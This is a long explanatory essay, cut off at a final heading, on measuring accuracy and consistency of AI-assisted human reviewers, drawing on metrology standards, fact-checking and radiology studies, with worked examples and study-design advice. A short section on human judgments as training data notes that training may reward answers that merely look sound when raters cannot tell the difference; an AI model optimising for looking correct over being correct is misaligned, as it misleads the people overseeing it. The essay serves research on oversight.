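# Accuracy and precision in measuring AI-assisted human reviewers

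## What an AI-assisted reviewer does, and the terms of measurement

An AI-assisted reviewer is a person who checks something, such as a factual claim, a piece of code or a medical scan, with help from an AI system that has processed the same item. In fact-checking, for example, a chatbot answers a user's question in a few paragraphs, and the reviewer has to decide whether one particular sentence is true. The reviewer can search the web. An AI assistant has already done so, and the reviewer sees some or all of its output next to the sentence.

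Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran this task at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's AI model. Their reviewers came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and had been screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Reviewers could choose among several labels, including "Accurate", "Disputed" and "Unsupported", and the researchers then counted everything other than "Accurate" as "Inaccurate". They compared these two-way judgments with gold labels, the answers treated as correct for scoring, which came from high-quality human raters. They scored "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

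The assistant split the sentence into its factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, used them to reason about each claim, and then gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and threw out badly formatted runs. The most common verdict became the assistant's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence score.

A reviewer can see all or part of this. Jain and colleagues tried nine arrangements on separate groups of people. One group saw only search results, and another also saw the selected quotations. Others saw a verdict alone, a verdict with a confidence score, or the whole chain of reasoning. Another arrangement was a "debate", which paired a written argument that the sentence was accurate with one that it was not.

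A reviewer still has to read a quotation and decide what it proves, but can accept a verdict without checking it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers with one of three aids: the full source document, passages from a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. The passages let them work faster than the full document did, at comparable quality. The explanation also sped them up, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate as a result.

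Studies usually report that AI assistance helps reviewers, and it often does. In the DeepMind study, unassisted reviewers were right on 75.1% of the sentences and the AI alone on 87.7%, so assistance had room to help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers the review of court rulings against a party that has failed to respond. Reviewers in that study gained more by accepting the assistant's correct recommendations than they lost by accepting its wrong ones.

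Reviewers with the same accuracy can differ in which claims they get wrong. Suppose the reviewers in two offices all judge 84 of 100 claims correctly. In the first office the errors are scattered, so a second opinion is very useful, because the next reviewer will probably get right a claim that the first got wrong. In the second office everyone uses the same assistant, which misleads them all on the same 16 claims, so a second opinion adds nothing. There is some reason to think that real assistance makes reviewers' errors more alike. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people a model's two leading answers made them more accurate on items the model had got right but gave no meaningful gain on items it had got wrong.

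### The bathroom scale

Measurement theory has had words for this difference for a long time, and a weighing scale is the easiest place to learn them. The example comes from Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, part of a statistics textbook. A person weighs 130 pounds. Their scale always aims 3 pounds too high. It is also old and rusty, so it sticks in a different spot each time and adds or takes away a little more. Three weighings in a row give 132, 134 and 131.5 pounds. Every reading has the same make-up:

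measured value = true value + bias + random error

The bias is +3 each time, and the random errors are −1, +1 and −1.5. To put a number on the scatter, take the average of the readings (132.5), square each reading's distance from it, add up the squares and divide by one less than the number of readings. The result is the variance:

((−0.5)² + 1.5² + (−1)²) / (3 − 1) = 1.75

Bias is a systematic error. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (third edition), the dictionary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably.

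Now suppose the owner cleans off the rust but doesn't correct the bias. The scale reads 133 every time, so its variance is zero, but every reading is 3 too high. Macmillan calls such a scale "perfectly reliable even if it is biased", which is correct in the statistical sense of "reliable" but very different from what most people mean when they call a colleague reliable. Repeated weighing won't reveal the error, because the readings all agree. The owner has to weigh something of known weight to find it. They can then simply subtract 3 from each reading, but only because they now know the error's size and direction.

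A badly rusted scale with no bias reads 125, 134 and 131 for the same 130-pound person. Its readings miss by 3.3 pounds on average, slightly worse than the steady scale's 3. Someone who can weigh themselves only once might sensibly prefer the steady scale, but someone who can repeat the weighing should prefer the rusty one. Its three readings average exactly 130, while a thousand readings from the steady scale average 133.

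*Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the formal definitions. Trueness is how close the average of a large number of results is to the true value. Precision is how closely independent results agree with one another, regardless of the true value. So the steady scale has perfect precision but poor trueness, and the rusty one has good trueness but poor precision. Two reviewers who have both read the same AI verdict do not give independent results in this sense.

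Precision also depends on what stays the same between measurements. ISO calls it repeatability when the same operator repeats the measurement with the same equipment after a short time, and reproducibility when operators, equipment and sites all differ. For reviewers, the nearest equivalents are whether one person gives the same verdict on the same sentence twice, and whether two people give the same verdict on it.

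"Accuracy" has two usages. In the older one it means only trueness, which is why people say a thing can be accurate without being precise. In ISO's current usage it covers both trueness and precision, so a result is accurate only if its total error, systematic and random together, is small. The rusty scale is therefore not accurate, however close the average of its readings is to the true weight. ISO made the change because many people already took "accuracy" to mean the total error. It promoted the new word "trueness" because doctors and lawyers, among others, objected to "bias". OIML asks people not to use "accuracy" for trueness or "precision" for accuracy, but in ordinary speech people still do.

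Human judgments also have both systematic and random error. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call the systematic part "bias" and the unwanted scatter "noise". One of their examples is the patent office, where the outcome of an application depends partly on which examiner receives it. A reviewer of AI output is in a similar position to that examiner, but the reviewer's verdict is "true" or "false", and ISO restricts its standard to results on a continuous scale.

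Nobody has direct access to the true value, so metrologists compare results with an accepted reference value. The 2026 draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* now defines accuracy and trueness in those terms. In studies of reviewers, the gold labels are the reference values. If a gold label is wrong, a reviewer who judges the claim correctly is scored as wrong.

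### Avoiding incorrect answers

Research on people working with AI already uses "precision" in another sense. *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (Fulbright, 2022) proposed two measures for such teams: cognitive accuracy, the tendency to produce the desired result, and cognitive precision, the tendency to produce nothing else. *On the Augmentation of Cognitive Accuracy and Cognitive Precision in Human/Cog Ensembles* (Fulbright, 2023) cites the ISO definitions and sets out the same two measures.

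Fulbright's cognitive measures differ from the ISO measures. If ten reviewers all return the same wrong answer, they agree perfectly, so their precision in ISO's sense is as high as it can be, but their cognitive precision is zero because none of them produced the desired result. Fulbright's 2022 paper mixes the two meanings. Its target diagram labels a tight cluster of misses "high precision", which fits ISO's definition but contradicts the one in the paper's text.

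In Fulbright's case study, 46 students had ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay targets from harming the grass on a shooting range. Fulbright chose one category of solution, changing the target itself, as the desired one. Some students received hints of the kind an AI might supply. The desired category made up 27% of solutions without hints, 40% with five hints, and 47% with ten. Fulbright reports the rise from 27% to 47% as a 74% gain in cognitive accuracy and a 27% gain in cognitive precision. But the precision figure is just the relative fall in the share of all other solutions, from 73% to 53%. It restates the accuracy result and doesn't measure whether a student would give the same answer again.

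A second experiment, which used puzzles, distinguishes the measures more clearly. Participants could submit wrong solutions and try again, and Fulbright counted the attempts. People without a hint averaged 18 to 22 attempts per puzzle, while people who had seen a worked example averaged 7 or 8. This is a useful finding about how many wrong answers people give before a right one, but it doesn't measure agreement between repeated judgments.

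Avoiding incorrect answers is a perfectly good goal and needs a name of its own. From here on, the terms are these.

- Accuracy is the share of all items that a reviewer judges correctly. An item without an answer counts as not correct. This is the normal usage in studies of right-or-wrong judgments, and it matches neither of the two older usages exactly.
- Consistency is what measurement theory calls precision: how closely repeated judgments of the same item agree, whether or not they are correct.
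- Answer precision is the share of the answers actually given that are correct.
- Coverage is the share of items on which the reviewer gives an answer instead of withholding it.

Answer precision makes little sense without coverage, since anyone can raise it by answering only the easy items. A reviewer who answers 60 claims out of 100 and gets 54 of them right has an answer precision of 90%, a coverage of 60% and an accuracy of 54%. (Accuracy is always the product of the other two.)

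The DeepMind assistant's confidence score measures consistency, since it records how often repeated runs of one model reach the same verdict. In the DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues found that higher agreement went fairly reliably with higher accuracy. They needed gold labels to establish this, because runs can agree on a wrong verdict.

### Human judgments as training data

AI developers have a particular interest in this because they use human judgments to train and test models. In the common method, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind of output that people rate highly. Jain and colleagues warn that if raters cannot tell a sound answer from one that merely looks sound, training may reward answers for looking sound. They also expect human judgment to remain necessary if AI systems take over most of the rating, since developers would still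 need people to train and evaluate those AI raters.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), names "Systematic human error" as a problem to solve. It lists causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The model being trained has more knowledge of the task than the people judging it, who may have AI assistants of their own. AISI asks whether these people tend to ignore the assistants or follow them slavishly. Slavish following is worse for training in at least one respect, because it can lead all the raters to make the same mistake, which does not cancel out over many ratings as scattered mistakes partly do.

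### A running example

The later calculations use an invented case with 100 claims, each either true or false, and gold labels that are all correct. An AI assistant gives a verdict on every claim and is right on 85. These are the AI-right claims, and the other 15 are the AI-wrong claims. Every reviewer answers every claim, so coverage is 100%.

| | Number of claims | Chance that an unassisted reviewer is right | Chance that an assisted reviewer is right |
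|---|---|---|---|
| AI-right claims | 85 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| AI-wrong claims | 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Expected accuracy on all 100 | | 75% | 83.75% |

The figure for assisted reviewers is 85 × 0.95 + 15 × 0.20 = 80.75 + 3 = 83.75 correct judgments out of 100.

Unassisted reviewers judge each claim independently of the other claims and of other reviewers. Assisted reviewers all see the same AI verdicts but otherwise judge independently too.

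These numbers are hypothetical. The 75% and the 85% are close to what Jain and colleagues measured for people and AI working separately, but the 0.95 and the 0.20 were chosen to give a strong contrast. The flat 0.75 is also a simplification, because claims that are hard for an AI tend to be somewhat hard for people. On the 280 sentences where the DeepMind assistant was least confident, its accuracy dropped from 87.7% to 60.5%, and that of the human majority vote dropped from 80.6% to 71.3%.

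## What precision can mean when a judgment is simply right or wrong

ISO 5725-1, the ISO standard on trueness and precision, covers only results on a continuous scale, such as a weight in pounds. In its model, each result is the sum of a general mean, a component specific to the laboratory, and a random error. A reviewer's verdict doesn't break down this way, because someone who calls a true claim false isn't wrong by an amount that one could subtract.

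The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Statistical Analysis for Evaluating the Precision of Binary Measurement Methods* (2024), a draft Indian edition of an ISO technical report, also explains that the ISO 5725 methods assume errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they don't suit data with only two possible values. It introduces five other methods for such data. ASTM, another standards organization, also excludes categorical results from its procedure for comparing laboratories, but notes that people can score them as numbers for many practical purposes.

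Food laboratories need a way to measure precision for yes-or-no results, because many of their tests report only whether a bacterium is present. *The determination of precision of qualitative measurement methods by interlaboratory experiments* (Wilrich, 2010) adapts the ISO approach to these tests. In Wilrich's model, each laboratory has its own sensitivity, or chance of detecting the bacterium, and results can vary within and between laboratories.

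*Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions* (Takeshita and Suzuki, 2020) extends the model and applies it to a study of *Listeria monocytogenes*, a cause of food poisoning. Ten laboratories tested for the bacterium five times each. Eight detected it every time and two detected it three times, so the average sensitivity was 92%. The estimated variance was 0.060 within laboratories and 0.016 between them. All of the variance within laboratories comes from the two that sometimes missed the bacterium. A laboratory that missed it all five times would have added none, because its results would have agreed with each other.

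Some yes-or-no results depend on an underlying quantity, such as the amount of a chemical in a sample. A specification from ISO (2023) covers tests of this kind. Laboratories can compare their levels of detection, roughly the smallest amount that each can find. This level is a number on a continuous scale, so precision has its usual meaning again. Fact-checking has no equivalent, because a false claim has no concentration that a researcher could lower until reviewers stop noticing it.

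A blood group is a better comparison because it is purely a category. *Nominal properties* (Nordin, 2021) presented draft definitions for such cases from the international vocabulary of metrology. The draft defined "examination reliability" instead of "examination uncertainty". Reliability here is the probability that a result is the same as the reference value. A separate vocabulary defines "examination trueness" as the fraction of results that match reference values. For right-or-wrong judgments, both amount to accuracy, so "trueness" has no separate meaning.

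Agreement can serve as a form of precision when results are categories. Kuselman, Gadrich and colleagues (2025), in *IUPAC/CITAC guide*, note that categories cannot be averaged, and they use "consensus" to mean how closely the responses of different laboratories agree. They add that laboratories may agree with one another but not with the certified category, and they recommend investigating when this happens.

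Accuracy and precision both have counterparts for verdicts. Accuracy corresponds to the share of verdicts that match the gold label, and precision to the agreement among the verdicts. You can't infer a scale's scatter from its bias, but the share of correct verdicts and the agreement among them are much more closely tied.

### One claim

The usual measure of a scale's total error is its mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between its readings and the true value. It splits exactly into two parts:

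mean squared error = bias² + variance

The steady bathroom scale, which always reads 3 pounds too high, has a mean squared error of 3² + 0 = 9. A scale with no bias and a variance of 9 has the same mean squared error. Someone who knows only the mean squared error can't tell the two scales apart, so the scatter is worth measuring separately.

Now take a single claim and a large group of reviewers, and let p be the chance that a reviewer picked at random judges the claim correctly. Score a correct judgment as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. (This gets around the problem of averaging categories, because the average of these scores is just the share of correct judgments.) The average score is p and a perfect score is 1, so the bias is 1 − p in size. A correct judgment has probability p and lies 1 − p above the average. An incorrect one has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance is therefore

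p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Adding the squared bias to the variance gives (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p, which is the error rate. The equation for the scale still holds, but p now determines both terms. Reviewers who are right about this claim 75% of the time must have a squared bias of 0.0625 and a variance of 0.1875, so no group with the same accuracy can have a lower variance.

Agreement works the same way. Two reviewers who judge independently agree if they are both right or both wrong, which has the probability

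p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Two independent judgments of the same claim, each right with probability p, agree 62.5% of the time when p is 0.75 and 90.5% when p is 0.95. So once accuracy on a single claim is known, consistency adds no information.

The rate at which reviewers agree doesn't determine how accurate they are. Reviewers agree 68% of the time whether p, the probability that a reviewer is right, is 0.8 or 0.2. A researcher who sees 68% agreement and has no gold label can't tell whether most reviewers are right or most are wrong.

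The formula can still treat reviewers as independent when they have all read the same AI verdict, because p already includes the verdict's effect. In the running example, a wrong verdict from the assistant lowers every reviewer's chance of being right to 0.20, and each reviewer then decides separately. The formula would fail if they also talked to one another.

### Many claims

With more than one claim, consistency becomes informative again, because two groups with the same overall accuracy can distribute their errors differently. Let m be the accuracy over all claims, which is the average of p. The average variance within claims is the average of p − p², or m minus the average of p². The variance of p between claims is the average of p² minus m². Putting these together gives

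average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p between claims

Takeshita and Suzuki's model contains the same relation with laboratories in place of claims. For a given accuracy the total variance is always m(1 − m), and only its division is open. If more of it lies between claims, less of it lies within them, and reviewers agree more:

chance that two reviewers agree = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2 × variance of p between claims

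So if two groups are equally accurate but reviewers in one agree more often, that group's errors are concentrated on fewer claims. The two offices each judge 84 of 100 claims correctly. If reviewers in the first office have the same 84% chance of judging each claim correctly, two of them agree 73.1% of the time. In the second office, the assistant misleads everyone on the same 16 claims, so the reviewers always agree.

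The running example gives these figures. The last row shows, for comparison, reviewers who are as accurate as the assisted ones but have the same chance of being right on every claim.

| | Accuracy (m) | Average variance within claims | Variance of p between claims | Two reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Assisted | 83.75% | 0.0644 | 0.0717 | 87.1% |
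| As accurate as assisted, errors spread evenly | 83.75% | 0.1361 | 0 | 72.8% |

Agreement rises from 62.5% to 87.1% with assistance, but only part of this rise is a gain in quality. People who are right more often also agree more often, which accounts for the first 10.3 points, up to 72.8%. The other 14.3 points come from errors concentrating on the 15 claims the AI got wrong.

Each assisted reviewer is more accurate than each unassisted one, but assisted reviewers are much worse at catching each other's mistakes when asked for a second opinion. The chance that a second reviewer is right about a claim that the first got wrong is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the error rate. This is 0.1875 / 0.25, or 75%, for unassisted reviewers and 0.0644 / 0.1625, or about 40%, for assisted reviewers.

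The same ratio appears in research on AI models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on each task and measured the fraction of error that came from variance, which they call "error-incoherence". For coding tasks, where a model's code passes or fails each test in a set, they used the squared bias and variance given above.

In one of their comparisons, real judges had about the same accuracy but different consistency. For each question, they split a model's runs by whether it reasoned for longer or shorter than its median. Average accuracy was similar in both halves, but variance made up substantially more of the error in the longer runs. This could matter for assisted reviewers, because if a model's mistakes vary from run to run, reviewers who each get a fresh run won't all see the same mistake. In the running example, they all see the same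 verdict.

Two complications make agreement harder to interpret than the running example suggests.

People's errors also cluster without any AI, since some claims are harder than others. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares people and 20 AI models on questions about images. For each model, the researchers simulated 100 responders with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors, and compared the actual disagreement with the simulated disagreement. They also used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 when they make errors on exactly the same items. When people could take their time, a participant's kappa with the other participants was 0.51 in one condition and 0.63 in another. These were human baselines, so a shared assistant can't explain the overlap. Before blaming an assistant for concentrated errors, a researcher has to show that they are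 more concentrated than those of unassisted reviewers on the same claims.

The other complication is that reviewers differ in skill, and the formulas so far treat them as interchangeable. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) gives a formula that allows for different accuracies. If two judges have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the items. Two reviewers at 75% would agree on 62.5%. A reviewer at 95% and another at 55% have the same average accuracy but would agree on only 54.5%, and they could not agree on more than 60% even if their errors were not independent. So if assistance helps weak reviewers catch up with strong ones, that may also raise agreement, and it would be a much more welcome reason for the increase.

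### When variation helps

Disagreement among reviewers can be useful. Machine-learning researchers worked out when in the 1990s, while trying to split the error rate of a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) into bias and variance. Variance is how much a classifier's predictions change with its training data. For reviewers, the equivalent is how much the verdict depends on who gives it. Friedman, in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, found that bias and variance combine very differently in classification than in squared error, and called the effects somewhat counterintuitive.

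*Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (Kohavi and Wolpert, 1996) proposed splitting the error rate into parts, including a variance that is never negative. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Survival Analysis Problems* (Sapir, 2011) restates the terms of this split for two categories. If the gold labels are certain, the bias term reduces to (1 − p)² and the variance term to p(1 − p), as above.

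This split is convenient for measuring agreement but awkward for deciding whether agreement is desirable. In the running example it gives unassisted reviewers a squared bias of 0.0625 on every claim, even though most of them get every claim right. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, starts instead from the most common answer. On a given claim, bias is 0 if that answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance is the chance that a reviewer gives a different answer from the most common one. Then

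error rate = variance, if the most common answer is right

error rate = 1 − variance, if the most common answer is wrong

With only two options, anyone who departs from a wrong answer must land on the right one. So variation hurts where the majority is right and helps where it is wrong. For the running example, in errors per 100 claims:

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (claims on which most reviewers are wrong) | 0 | 15 |
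| Added by variation where most are right | 25 | 4.25 |
| Removed by variation where most are wrong | 0 | −3 |
| Total errors | 25 | 16.25 |

This is a much bigger change than the fall in errors from 25 to 16.25 suggests. Every error that unassisted reviewers make is a departure from a correct majority. If they could all be made to give the most common answer, they would make no errors at all. Assisted reviewers who did the same would still make 15, so perfect consistency would hardly help them. (Majority votes depend on this same difference.)

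Increasing agreement could even reduce accuracy. Suppose the assisted reviewers' employer decides that they disagree too much and encourages them to trust the assistant. Their performance on AI-right claims stays the same, but on AI-wrong claims the share who resist the wrong verdict falls from 20% to 5%. Agreement between two reviewers rises from 87.1% to 90.5%, while accuracy falls from 83.75% to 81.5%, because the reviewers who disagreed with the majority on those 15 AI-wrong claims were right.

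Kohavi and Wolpert saw the possibility of negative variance as a major shortcoming of earlier work. Domingos replied that under his definition variance is never negative, but it can either raise or lower the error rate. That seems right, and for reviewers this change in the direction of the effect is the most useful part of the analysis.

The results are easy to misreport because, as Hägele and colleagues explain, one can't average the bias and the variance separately and then add them. In the running example, assisted reviewers have an average bias of 0.15 and an average variance of 0.0725. Adding these gives an error rate of 22.25%, but the real rate is 16.25%, because the variance on claims the AI got wrong should be subtracted. Some ways of scoring errors have no additive split into bias and variance. According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), exactly when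 such a split exists was still an open question.

In practice, researchers also have to estimate p from a handful of reviewers. Suppose five people judge a claim and four are right. Putting 0.8 into p(1 − p) gives 0.16. But four of the ten possible pairs of reviewers disagree, and the variance is half that rate, or 0.20. The first figure is too low because it also counts each reviewer as agreeing with themselves. *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020) gives the uncorrected version, averaged over items, under the name "Kohavi-Wolpert variance". If l of S judges are right about an item, it contributes l(S − l)/S². Replacing S² with S(S − 1) fixes the problem. Kohavi and Wolpert warned that estimates from raw frequencies are biased and showed how to correct them. With five reviewers, the uncorrected figure is a fifth too low, which is enough to make a group look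 noticeably more consistent than it is.

### Hitting the right answer and avoiding the wrong one

In a forced choice, the reviewer has to answer "true" or "false", so every judgment is either correct or incorrect, and the two shares always add up to 100%. A study that reports that assisted reviewers "were right more often and made fewer mistakes" has therefore reported the same finding twice, as Fulbright's clay-target study did.

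The two goals can separate if there is more than one judgment of each claim. Suppose a false claim causes harm only if two reviewers both miss it. What matters then is that at least one of them is right. In another setting any mistake causes harm, so both have to be right. In the running example these change in opposite directions:

| | At least one of two reviewers is right | Both reviewers are right |
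|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 93.75% | 56.25% |
| Assisted | 90.2% | 77.3% |

Assistance makes it much more likely that both reviewers in a pair are right, and slightly less likely that at least one of them is right. The accuracy of individual reviewers alone doesn't determine either probability. A researcher who has only one judgment per claim and measures an accuracy of 83.75% knows only that agreement between interchangeable reviewers could be anywhere from 72.8% to 100%.

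Letting reviewers withhold an answer also separates the goals, since someone who says "I can't tell" avoids a wrong answer without giving a right one. Counting different kinds of error separately does too, because reviewers might accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones, with no change in accuracy. Unless a study makes one of these three changes, it has only one thing to measure, whatever name it uses.

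### More options, and numerical scores

With three or more options, accuracy no longer determines consistency, even on a single claim, because reviewers can choose different wrong answers. Suppose reviewers can label a claim "accurate", "disputed" or "unsupported", and 60% of them choose the correct label. If the rest all choose the same wrong label, two reviewers agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the rest split evenly between the two wrong labels, two reviewers agree 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²).

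If researchers merge all the labels other than "accurate", as Jain and colleagues did, a reviewer who chose "Disputed" and one who chose "Unsupported" count as agreeing. Merging is reasonable if the only question is whether the claim is accurate, but any figure for consistency then applies to the merged labels, not the ones the reviewers chose.

More options also make variation less useful, because someone who departs from a wrong majority may pick another wrong answer. If 50% of reviewers choose one wrong answer, 20% choose the right one and 30% choose other wrong answers, only two-fifths of those who depart from the majority are right. Domingos shows that the benefit of variation shrinks to exactly this fraction of its size with two options, and concludes that, other things being equal, the tolerance for variance falls as the number of categories grows.

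When reviewers give numerical scores, bias and variance are separate quantities again, as with the bathroom scale, even for one claim. Suppose a claim is true, and reviewers rate how likely it is to be true from 0 to 100. In one group everyone answers 70. In another, half answer 40 and half answer 100. The average is 70 in both groups, so the squared bias is 30² = 900 in both, but the variance is 0 in the first group and 900 in the second. Hägele and colleagues use this kind of split between bias and variance for models that state probabilities, based on the Brier score, which is the squared error of a stated probability.

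Turning the scores into verdicts changes how much the errors matter. If a score above 50 counts as "true", everyone in the first group is right, despite a bias of 30 points, but only half of the second group is. A group whose members all answered 45 would be just as consistent as the first group and entirely wrong. A researcher who keeps only the verdicts can't see that the groups at 70 and 45 were 25 points apart, or that a small push in the wrong direction from an assistant could have moved every reviewer across the cutoff.

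## Designing a study that can tell the two apart

If every reviewer in a study judges different claims, the researchers can calculate accuracy but not consistency, because no claim has two verdicts to compare. They can't fix this after collecting the data, so they have to plan for both measures beforehand.

### Which conditions to compare

A study needs to test people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Comparing assisted people with unassisted people shows whether the AI helped, and comparing assisted people with the AI alone shows whether it was worth including people.

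Another useful comparison is with the rule "always accept the AI's answer", which needs no participants. In the running example, this rule is right on 85% of claims, while assisted reviewers are right on 83.75%. They gain 3 correct judgments per 100 claims by overruling wrong verdicts and lose 4.25 by overruling right ones. The rule is also perfectly consistent, since any two people who follow it always agree. Reviewers who accepted every answer without checking would therefore improve in both accuracy and consistency, so a rise in both doesn't prove that reviewers are checking carefully.

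The rule scores the same as the AI alone only if reviewers see the answer that the researchers score. In the DeepMind study, reviewers who saw a single overall verdict saw the assistant's most common verdict, which was also the one scored. Reviewers in the debate condition saw both verdicts, so they had no single answer to accept. The same problem arises in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where the AI's score came from the most common of 20 answers but one group of reviewers saw two candidate answers.

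The assisted and unassisted conditions should differ only in whether reviewers have the AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, both groups used the same website, checklist and ten-minute limit. This makes the comparison fair, but the unassisted group's results don't show how well courts do now, because court staff spend about four minutes on a case and the checklist may have helped that group.

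Researchers can assign each person to one condition, or have everyone judge some items with the AI and some without. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a review of trials, found that 69% randomized people and 19% randomized individual decisions. If the same people work in both conditions, differences in skill cancel out, but habits they pick up with the AI may carry over to the items they judge without it. Researchers looked at such carryover, or at how the effect changed with repeated use, in only 18.6% of the trials.

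The conditions should also run at the same time. In the DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of reviewers in several waves, and unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last as people gained practice. Anyone who compared unassisted reviewers from the first wave with assisted reviewers from the last could have credited the AI with several percentage points that came from practice.

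### Several reviewers for the same items

Radiology's standard design for this problem is the multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists ("readers") interpret the same scans ("cases"), typically both with and without the new tool. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cares about both readers and cases because conclusions can extend to other doctors and other patients only if the sample represents both and the analysis accounts for the variation in both.

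The design makes it possible to divide up the variation in the results. Score each judgment 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

score = overall accuracy + reviewer + item + reviewer-by-item + repetition

The reviewer term covers differences in how well people judge claims, and the item term covers differences in how easy the claims are for everyone. The reviewer-by-item term, or interaction, covers cases such as a nurse who does unusually well on a claim about vaccines. The repetition term covers changes in a person's verdict when they judge the same claim again. Each term has its own variance, called a variance component.

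For assisted reviewers in the running example, the variance between claims was 0.0717 and the variance within claims was 0.0644. The within-claim variance combines every source of variation except the claim itself. Suppose that reviewers judge some claims twice and contradict themselves 8% of the time. The variance from this inconsistency is half the disagreement rate, or 0.04. Suppose also that reviewers' overall accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a variance of 0.0025. The remaining 0.0219 is the interaction between reviewer and claim.

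| Source | Variance | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.0717 | More items |
| Reviewer | 0.0025 | More reviewers |
| Reviewer-by-item | 0.0219 | More items or more reviewers |
| Repetition | 0.0400 | More items, more reviewers or more repeats |
| Total | 0.1361 | |

If r reviewers each judge the same n items once, the uncertainty in their measured accuracy is

variance of measured accuracy = item / n + reviewer / r + (interaction + repetition) / (n × r)

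With 5 reviewers and 100 claims, the 95% interval is ±7.2 points. With 50 reviewers it is ±5.5, and with an unlimited number it would still be ±5.2, because there are only 100 claims.

Radiologists usually analyze such studies with one of two related methods. The method of Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz leaves out one case at a time and recalculates each reader's score, to find how much the score depends on that case. Obuchowski and Rockette's method begins with each reader's overall score in each condition:

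reader's score = mean + condition + reader + condition-by-reader + error

The condition-by-reader term captures how much more the tool helps some readers than others. The method has no separate term for cases, but it estimates the correlations between the errors of readers who interpret the same cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes the first method as a special case of the second.

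The Obuchowski-Rockette method assumes that two readers' errors are equally correlated with and without the AI. A shared AI could easily make those errors more correlated, so a researcher interested in consistency should estimate agreement separately for each condition.

Hillis and Schartz also show that extra cases can make up for having fewer readers only up to a point. They used data from five radiologists who had looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan, and compared the scans by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A new study would need 170 cases with six readers, or 213 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

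The recommended minimum is four readers for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, researchers can treat the readers as fixed, but the conclusions apply only to those people. The readers should also resemble the people who will do the actual reviewing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them used novices.

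*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to an AI that detects a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Echo IQ, the AI's maker. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds in two sessions, with the AI's output provided for half of the ultrasounds in each session. The researchers reported accuracy and consistency separately, as they should. With the AI, accuracy, measured by AUC, rose from 0.865 to 0.883, and consistency, measured by kappa (agreement beyond chance), rose from 0.641 to 0.667. Neither rise was statistically significant, though the abstract lists better agreement among readers as a benefit of the AI.

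### Judging the same item twice

Factories test measuring instruments with a similar design, called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. In one common version, two operators each measure the same ten parts twice. This measures both repeatability, the variation when the same operator measures a part again, and reproducibility, the variation between operators.

A gauge study can separate these even if no one knows the true size of any part. A study of reviewers also needs gold labels, because reviewers who accepted every AI answer would get a perfect result in a gauge study even if the answers were wrong.

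Reviewers may also remember their earlier verdicts. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that radiology studies often separate two readings of a case by at least a month for this reason. Playford and colleagues left four weeks. Reviewers don't have to repeat every item. If 25 reviewers each repeat 20 items, the study has 500 pairs of verdicts, which is enough for a rough estimate of how often reviewers contradict themselves.

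The AI's output for the same item can also vary from run to run. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats this randomness as a further variance component. If each reviewer sees only one fresh output per item, researchers can't separate this component from the residual variation. They could save one output per item and show it to everyone, but the reviewers may then agree more than they would if each had a fresh run. If there are enough reviewers, it is better to save several outputs per item and show each one to several reviewers.

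### Whether reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer

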